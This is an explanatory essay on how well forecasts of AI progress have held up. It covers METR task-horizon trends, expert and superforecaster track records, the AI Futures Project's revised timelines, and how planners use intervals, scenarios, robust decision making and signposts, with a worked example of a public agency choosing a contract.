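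People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show whose long-range view was better.

### Early results for 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a new edition of the survey, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so they don't have final scores yet. Some forecasts from a separate panel have already proved wrong because AI passed the predicted values early.

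The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

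Todd, a member of the panel, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. About eight months before Todd's prediction, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so newer information didn't guarantee a better forecast. Todd says he erred because he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

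The panel made a similar mistake with task horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest task horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters said 3.5 hours. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's long-run estimate from 2025. In January, METR had published a shorter estimate of 4.3 months, which would have given about six hours.

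On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a task horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In three weeks, the measured horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecast for December. METR's November record corresponds to a horizon of roughly 5.4 hours at 80% success. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine. Extending the recent trend would have predicted this better than the typical expert did, about eight months ahead.

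### Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra's January forecast started from the trend since 2019, in which task horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Continuing that trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up.

By March she thought this was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

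The January median is so far 11% lower than the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, and the March guess is at least 3.7 times too high. If the record keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it will reach about 37 hours by the end of the year, near the top of her January interval of 15 to 40 hours. Reaching 100 hours would take almost two doublings after that release.

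The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between forecast and outcome. METR's previous change, in January, raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. A shift of that size in either direction would put the November record at 17 to 42 hours on the earlier tasks, and a systematic timing error as large as the one ErnestScribbler tested would widen this range to 12 to 62 hours. The January forecast could be clearly too high or too low, depending on where in that range the true value falls, but 100 hours is above the whole range. No one can check the March guess on the tasks Cotra had in mind, though, because that suite had too few long tasks to measure a 100-hour horizon.

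The newer forecast did worse because it was raised too much in response to METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Steady growth from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to 24 hours at the end of the year would have put the record at about 6.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. METR's estimate was 1.9 times that, but it was so imprecise that the difference was only about one standard error. Even a forecaster who took the 12 hours as exact and kept the old growth rate would have raised the year-end forecast only to about 44 hours. The rest of the increase came from expecting faster growth.

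### Forecasts several years ahead

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks for the following four summers. For MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected 12.7% in June 2022. The best model, Google's Minerva, scored 50.3%, so the forecast was 1.9 logits too low. Google had published that result days before the deadline. A week earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high.

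Forecasts of dates reach further ahead. Participants in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which respondents estimated when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median forecast | Actual date |
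|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Famous open maths problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The superforecasters expected it to take 13 years, but it took three. The researchers expected it to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

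But a list like this overstates how badly people forecast dates. If a forecast says something will happen in 2035, we may already know that it was too late, but we can't yet know that it was right or too early. The long-range forecasts we can score today are therefore mostly ones that were too late. Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed don't have this problem, and the 2025 survey shows misses in both directions. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

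Most forecasts in the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues began in 2016, can't be scored yet. In 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047. Part of the shift could be due to a change in who answered, since the 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents and drew on six publication venues instead of two.

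The wording of the question affected the forecasts far more than that year of news did. In 2023, when the survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, which was 69 years later than when it asked about all tasks. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a full distribution to those three points and then combine everyone's distributions, and both steps involve choices.

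### How fast judgement decays

Outside AI, the best-known evidence on long-range forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of forecasts from political experts starting in the 1980s. He found that their accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues later scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts about events that rarely happen. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter leads. Experts have forecast AI somewhat better than superforecasters, so accuracy might fall more slowly there. Even so, Tetlock's five-year limit is probably too generous for AI capabilities, because he chose slow-moving subjects, in which "no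 change" is usually right. A task horizon that doubles every four months would double 15 times in five years.

Measuring the decay properly would require the same forecasters to predict the same kinds of quantities at many leads. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) did this with AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Each AI read a report on turn 60 and predicted quantities such as a country's treasury, technologies and number of cities at seven later dates, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. Averaged over nine models, the error of the predicted distributions, measured by a scaled continuous ranked probability score, rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210.

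That is a 4.8-fold increase for a sevenfold increase in lead. Independent shocks alone would produce about a 2.6-fold increase, and a wrong growth rate would produce a sevenfold one. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 to 0.264, so at the longest lead the models did worse than if they had always answered 50%. Their intervals also failed at the two longest leads, where about half of the treasury outcomes fell below a model's 10th percentile, instead of the expected 10%.

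A game with fixed rules is a poor stand-in for AI progress, and human forecasters' accuracy may decline differently over longer horizons. Lee and colleagues had only ten human participants, who answered 24 questions. Their combined forecasts were about as good as assigning equal probability to every possible answer.

### Testing forecasts by their revisions

Long-range forecasts can be partly tested before their outcomes are known. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today, so nobody should be able to use today's information to predict the direction of a good forecast's next revision.

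The size of the revisions is also informative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability p₀ and keeps revising it until the event happens (1) or doesn't (0). If each revision is unpredictable, the revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

expected sum of squared revisions = p₀(1 − p₀).

If a forecast starts at 50%, its squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average, including the final jump to 0 or 1. A forecaster who switches between 40% and 60% every month for a year reaches 12 × 0.2² = 0.48 before that jump. This could happen by chance on one question, but a forecaster who does it on many questions is overreacting to news.

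For a quantity, the same reasoning means expected revisions can't be larger than the initial uncertainty. Cotra's January interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.58 in the natural logarithm. Her March revision moved the median from 24 hours to 100, a shift of 1.43 in the logarithm, or about 2.4 standard deviations. That had less than a 1% chance under her January distribution, so either the January interval was too narrow or the March revision was too large. The November result mostly supports the second explanation.

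In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual revisions were less one-sided, as 15% of people moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down. Superforecasters ended up about where the experts had started, so they may have been slow to take the experts' views into account. One round of revisions isn't enough to tell whether this shift was predictable.

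### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, has revised its dates often enough to allow the test. It is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to surpass humans, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The milestones have changed along with the dates. A superhuman coder can do all the coding that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for the company's whole research staff.

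| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: median 2030 (80% interval 2026 to after 2050) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's task-horizon model: from 2027 to 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027 |

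The May 2025 revision moved the date back, and the three rounds of 2026 all moved dates forward, though August's change was small. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so these three are only weak evidence of a predictable bias.

Median dates also complicate the test, because they can move predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. If an event is equally likely to happen at any time, its median date moves a year later for every year it doesn't happen. A fairer test would track the probability that a specific milestone arrives before a fixed date.

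Several of the revisions came from changes in method rather than developments in AI. Lifland changed his models in May 2025 after others criticized them. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a programming error that had shifted one model's median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists METR's new task suite among the reasons for the earlier dates, as well as results from new models. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what task horizon an automated coder would need (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

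In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, though averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. Some indicators were ahead of the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. By contrast, Naam calculates that the scenario's figures for the length of real research tasks are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies, although the companies may time tasks differently.

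The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They then moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher earlier by about a year or more. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

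An outcome that a model gave a 4% chance should sometimes happen, but it is a good reason to doubt the model. How much to update depends on how reliable the new evidence is. At the lower end of METR's range for the total speed-up, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Treating the 1.7 figure as exact would repeat the mistake of treating Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure as exact.

The new date doesn't depend entirely on that number. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their other simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7-fold in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. The choice of method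 alone changes the forecast by more than a year, even though every method places the event less than two years away.

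## When to replace a point forecast with scenarios

A single date doesn't show disagreement between forecasting methods, such as those of the AI Futures Project. A forecaster can show more of the uncertainty with an interval, a probability density or a set of scenarios. Each takes more work or different evidence, so a planner needs a reason to ask for it.

### What each form needs

A point forecast needs a method and a reason to think that its usual error is harmless.

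A forecast interval has to be based on evidence about the size of the errors. If past errors are independent and the next one comes from the same distribution, the next error will fall between the smallest and largest of n past errors with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). A 90% interval built this way requires 19 independent errors. Seven years of quarterly data contained only three separate two-year windows for a backtest, enough for a 50% interval. An interval with higher coverage has to come from a model of how errors grow.

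A density also requires estimating the shape of the tails and a weight for each plausible model. It is worth having when underestimates and overestimates have different costs. If each unit of shortfall costs *a* and each unit of excess costs *b*, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to prepare for the a/(a + b) quantile of the density. A company that loses four times as much per unit of missing capacity as per unit of idle capacity should therefore plan for the 80th percentile.

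Scenarios suit cases where nobody can defend a probability distribution over outcomes, or where the distribution has separate peaks with different causes. A scenario set does not need error statistics, but each future needs a coherent causal story, and at least two futures should call for different decisions, because otherwise the scenarios cannot affect the choice.

### Errors that change the decision

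To decide whether a point forecast is enough, a planner can work out the best action at each end of a reasonable interval around it. If the same action is best at both ends, the point forecast is enough, even if it could be wrong by a factor of 10. If the best actions differ, the point forecast isn't enough, and the planner needs either probabilities to weigh the two actions or a third action that works tolerably at both ends.

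### When models disagree more than each is uncertain

The *law of total variance* splits the uncertainty about a date T into two parts:

variance of T = average variance within the models + variance between the models' means.

For two models with weights w and 1 − w, variances v₁ and v₂, and means d months apart, this is

variance of T = wv₁ + (1 − w)v₂ + w(1 − w)d².

The linear and quadratic curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit METR's past results about equally well, so equal weights are a natural start. For the date when AI reaches a one-month task horizon, the steps are:

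1. The 95% intervals are 14 months wide for the linear curve and 19 for the quadratic. A bell curve's 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviations are 3.6 and 4.8 months.
2. The variances are 12.8 and 23.5, which average 18.1.
3. The mean dates, September 2028 and November 2027, are 10 months apart. The variance between them is ¼ × 10² = 25.
4. Disagreement between the models therefore accounts for 25/(25 + 18.1), or 58%, of the total.

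For a 125-year task, the standard deviations are 7.1 and 11.2 months and the means are 31 months apart. The spread within the distributions contributes 88.5 to the combined variance, and the disagreement between their means contributes 240, or 73% of the total. With equal weights, disagreement accounts for more than half of the variance whenever the gap between the means is more than twice the typical standard deviation.

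The shares depend on the weights:

| Weight on the linear curve | Share from disagreement, one-month task | Share from disagreement, 125-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 42% |
| 20% | 43% | 58% |
| 50% | 58% | 73% |
| 80% | 52% | 70% |
| 90% | 39% | 60% |

The shares also depend on which models the analyst includes. Adding the power-law curve and giving each of the three models a third of the weight lowers the shares to 47% and 62%. But the power law's dates are close to the quadratic's, so this in effect puts two thirds of the weight on acceleration. Allowing for errors in the human task times would also lower the shares. If doing so doubled the variance within each of Moss's models, the equal-weight shares would be 41% and 58%.

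Averaging the two models' dates is a poor way to settle their disagreement. For the 125-year task, the average is March 2031, before the linear curve's 95% interval begins. If both curves have bell-shaped errors, that date is about half as likely as the quadratic curve's central date and a third as likely as the linear curve's. A planner would do better with both models' dates and an explanation of what would make each one right.

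The saturating curve almost never reaches either task length, so it has no mean date to put into the formula. A forecaster who takes this curve seriously should instead give the probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed date.

Some forecasts disagree because they define the target differently. On Moss's linear curve, AI reaches 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029 if the tasks are of average difficulty for their length, but in October 2030 if they are randomly selected. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gives much longer task horizons for random tasks, so the gap may be smaller. Either way, the planner has to choose the definition that matches the decision, because an average of the two dates would not be a forecast under either definition.

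### Breaks and outcomes that no model includes

When a break is likely, the prediction interval becomes misleading before the central forecast becomes useless. If breaks occur at a rate of two every seven years and each one pushes the outcome outside the interval, a 90% interval would contain the outcome only about 68% of the time at one year and 50% at two. Small or late breaks would reduce coverage less. If the forecaster can say how large breaks usually are, widening the forecast distribution is enough. Scenarios are more useful when a break could go in either direction and each direction would call for a different response.

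The models also omit other outcomes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that no catastrophe, government or self-imposed slowdown, or major supply-chain disruption would occur before AI could outperform the best human programmers. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast, which also allowed for influences such as geopolitics and the wider economy, had a median of 2030. He based this two-to-three-year adjustment on judgement, and more data on task horizons would not have improved it.

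An outcome deserves its own scenario if it would change what the planner does, even if it is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares this approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft, and people directed and checked it.

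### How planners build scenarios

Scenario planning grew out of work at RAND after the Second World War, according to *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008). Herman Kahn used it to think through how a nuclear war might start, since there was no record from which to calculate probabilities. Shell took it up later, after relying on a detailed forecasting system called Unified Planning Machinery. *Polyscene* (2026) describes the scenarios Shell's planners produced. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply, while in another, no crisis occurred and growth continued.

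Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's scenario work, separated what events had already made nearly certain from what was still open. His example was heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, which means floods downstream within days. The closest equivalent in AI is the data centres now under construction. They belong in every scenario for the next two years, but scenarios can differ on how willing the owners are to keep investing.

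Paul Schoemaker turned scenario planning into a series of steps in the 1990s. Planners define the decision and the period, list the trends and uncertainties that matter, and choose the most important uncertainties. They combine these into a few themes and check that each combination makes sense. A common version uses two uncertainties with two outcomes each, which gives four scenarios.

Adding uncertainties quickly produces too many combinations. The first version of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science developed in 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, or 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other, removed the incoherent combinations and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

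*The Scenario Culture* (2019) recommends having an independent party design the scenarios, as planners for nuclear accidents often do. Planners who write their own scenarios can easily leave out the futures in which their plan fails.

### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a proposed plan and search for futures in which it fails, whereas scenario workshops usually start with the futures and then ask what to do. The analysts use a computer model to test the plan and its alternatives under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. For each combination, they calculate the plan's *regret*, which is its cost minus the cost of the best available plan under those assumptions.

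The analysts then look for the conditions that the high-regret futures share. For instance, a plan might fail mainly when growth slows while prices rise. They make that combination a scenario, change the plan to cope with it, and run the test again. This usually produces a plan that is seldom the best but rarely very bad.

The method needs a model that links the assumptions to the costs, and it can miss any future that the analysts left out of that model. It doesn't need agreed probabilities at the start. The planner can bring them in at the end by asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better.

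### Do scenarios improve judgement?

The evidence that scenarios reduce biases in judgment is mixed. Schoemaker found in experiments that working through scenarios made people give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which should help overconfident people. *Polyscene* reports mixed evidence that scenario planning counters tunnel vision and anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure.

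*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, describes experiments on how scenarios affect forecasts. In one, people forecast demand for mobile phones from past data and a model's predictions. Those who also read an optimistic scenario made larger adjustments to those predictions. In another, people who read one scenario and then its opposite gave more extreme forecasts than people who read only one. A planner who presents a best case and then a worst case could therefore make readers' forecasts more extreme. The review calls the benefits of scenarios for accuracy "only circumstantial".

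These experiments tested short forecasting tasks, while most organisations use scenarios to choose a strategy. The Government Office for Science says that departments used its first set of scenarios widely, which shows demand but doesn't show that decisions improved. A proper test would compare, years later, the results of similar plans made with and without scenarios, which is hard to arrange.

### Vivid stories and missing scores

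Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, and their typical estimate was 0.47%. An invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break, with or without an invasion. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has an 11% chance of happening in full.

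Scenarios without probabilities can't be given a Brier score. If they come with a caveat that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios, almost any outcome is consistent with the set. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop readers from supplying their own. Someone who gives four scenarios equal time in a meeting is close to treating each as 25% likely.

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. They describe scenarios as often "too panoramic" to be useful and forecasts as too narrow, in a passage quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). They suggest finding events that would happen earlier or more often in one scenario than in the others. Forecasters then give probabilities for these *signposts*, and those forecasts can be scored within months.

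*Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a simplified version for the center's forecasting website. For a large question, such as tension between the United States and China, the team chose measurable quantities that bear on it and combined the forecasts of those quantities.

A signpost is useful only if the scenarios predict clearly different values for it. METR's November 2026 measurement of 27 hours fell between the 20 hours implied by Moss's linear curve and the 40 implied by the quadratic. Given METR's measurement error, that result is only 1.3 times as likely under the linear curve as under the quadratic, even if both curves are treated as exact. A planner who started at 50:50 would therefore move only to 56:44 in favor of the linear curve. By November 2027, the curves would be about fivefold apart, and one measurement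 could distinguish them much better, provided that METR still had tasks long enough to make it.

Conditional forecasts can show in advance how much a signpost would change a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' progress in two. They gave an 18% chance if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That signpost would more than double the probability but still leave the event unlikely.

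Signposts also need exact definitions. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising slow scenarios once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler by March 2026, yet METR's longest task horizon that November was 27 hours. Unless the signpost specifies a list of projects and a required success rate, people could argue about whether AI has passed it.

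This approach answers much of the objection about scoring, but forecasters can still score well on every signpost and disagree about which scenario the signposts support.

### How published AI scenarios treat probability

| Work | Futures | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Four levels of progress by 2030 | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The OECD's four | None for the scenarios, some for single events |
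| Government Office for Science | Five, from six uncertainties | Outside its scope |
| *AI 2027* | One detailed path with two endings | Wide distributions in separate forecasts |

In the OECD's February 2026 report *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great. But the experts they consulted mostly expected AI to reach a level within the two middle scenarios, where progress slows or continues, though they considered a much wider range plausible. Treating all four scenarios as equally likely therefore discards some of the experts' information.

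The scenarios include numerical rules for task horizons, which allows an early check. The table starts from 137 minutes, METR's figure for GPT-5 in August 2025, which Hobbs and colleagues give as the longest measured horizon. It then applies each rule for 15 months.

| Scenario | Rule | Task horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops after one more doubling | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 30% longer | 8.5 hours |
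| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 10 hours |
| Progress accelerates | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10% less | 11 hours |
| METR's measurement | | 27 hours |

The measured value is more than twice the highest path. Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks. METR's January update raised GPT-5's value by 55%, but raising every path by the same percentage puts the highest at only 17 hours.

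Hobbs and colleagues call the projections illustrative, and the projections could still be right about 2030 if progress slows later. But all four paths start with a seven-month doubling time and differ in how growth changes from there, although METR had suggested in March 2025 that the doubling time for recent models was about four months. At that speed, the same starting point gives about 31 hours. Because the paths left out disagreement about the current growth rate, the range for this series was too narrow for the first year, even though it looked wide by 2030.

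The rule for acceleration is also partly arbitrary. Hobbs and colleagues say that if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, rather than 10% less, the fastest scenario would arrive in 2027. If each took only 3% less, it could arrive in 2034.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts these four scenarios and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. It concludes that governments should prepare for several of them. This is reasonable if preparation is cheap, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

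The Government Office for Science published an updated set of five AI scenarios in June 2026. They cover AI's capability, who has access to it, how secure and widely used it is, what happens to jobs and how far countries cooperate. Two of the scenarios therefore have the same slow technical progress but different levels of disruption from AI. All five leave out new British policy so that departments can test their own policies.

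The set gives no estimates of likelihood, but choosing its scenarios still required judgements about what is likely. Even its slowest path has AI in 2030 substantially more capable than today's, so no scenario has progress stalling. When the health department adapted the set, it treated high AI capability as given and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. Planners can use these to test whether a health plan copes with very capable AI, but not whether it fails if AI is less capable than expected.

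CFG's *The future of AI* covers a wider range, with five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly for their diversity.

*AI 2027* follows one course of events in great detail rather than covering a broad set of scenarios. The detail makes hidden assumptions easier to find and criticise. Its forecasters published their probabilities separately, with 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder but a wide range around it. Readers who know only the story could easily miss that the whole sequence is far less likely than a superhuman coder arriving in 2027.

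### One contract at three leads

Suppose a public agency has to rewrite an old payments system, and each programming job involved would take a person about a month, or 167 working hours. The agency can hire contractors or leave the jobs to AI, which it would trust if AI succeeded at 80% of them. METR's November record corresponds to a task horizon of about 5.4 hours at 80% success, so that horizon would have to double almost five more times to reach a month.

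In six months, the task horizon at 80% success would reach 10 hours if it doubles every 7 months, or 17 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. To reach 167 hours, it would have to double about every five weeks, three times as fast as METR's latest estimate. No reasonable forecast error would change the decision, so a point forecast is enough and the agency should sign an ordinary contract.

Two years ahead, the same growth rates give a range of 58 to 549 hours, which includes 167. If the agency treats the two rates as the ends of an 80% interval and allows for measurement error, the chance that AI will be ready is about 53%. But if task horizons for the agency's own jobs are five times shorter than METR's, the chance falls to about 5%. Uncertainty about whether METR's tasks resemble the agency's work matters more here than the exact shape of the trend.

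The agency could also pay extra for a clause that lets it end the contract early. The table uses made-up costs, with an ordinary contract set at 100.

| Plan | Cost if AI is ready | Cost if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Rely on AI | 20 | 160 | 60 |
| Contract with an exit clause | 30 | 110 | 10 |

The exit clause has the lowest expected cost if the chance that AI will be ready is between 12.5% and 83%. The two estimates, 53% and 5%, average 29%, so the agency should buy the clause. Even if the true chance is 5%, the clause raises the expected cost only from 100 to 106. A rough probability is enough for this decision, so more work on the forecast would be worth little.

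Applied over five years from November 2026, the OECD's rules give a task horizon at 80% success of about 11 hours if progress stalls, 156 hours if it slows and 2,050 hours if it continues. If progress accelerates, the result is so far beyond a month that the number means little. Under the middle estimate of the break rate, the current trend has only a 24% chance of lasting five years. Who has access to AI systems also matters. In one of the British scenarios, the United States controls the strongest systems, and in another, many suppliers offer cheap open models.

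A single date or average is a poor basis for a plan here, but some preparations help in most of these futures. The agency can write automated tests and clear documentation, which both contractors and AI would use. It can also avoid contracts longer than two years, keep enough staff to run the system without outside help, and make sure it can change AI suppliers.

The agency can also choose 30 finished jobs now, keep them private, and test the best available AI on them every year. If the AI completes at least 24 of them to the standard the agency required from its contractors, the agency can start using the exit clause.
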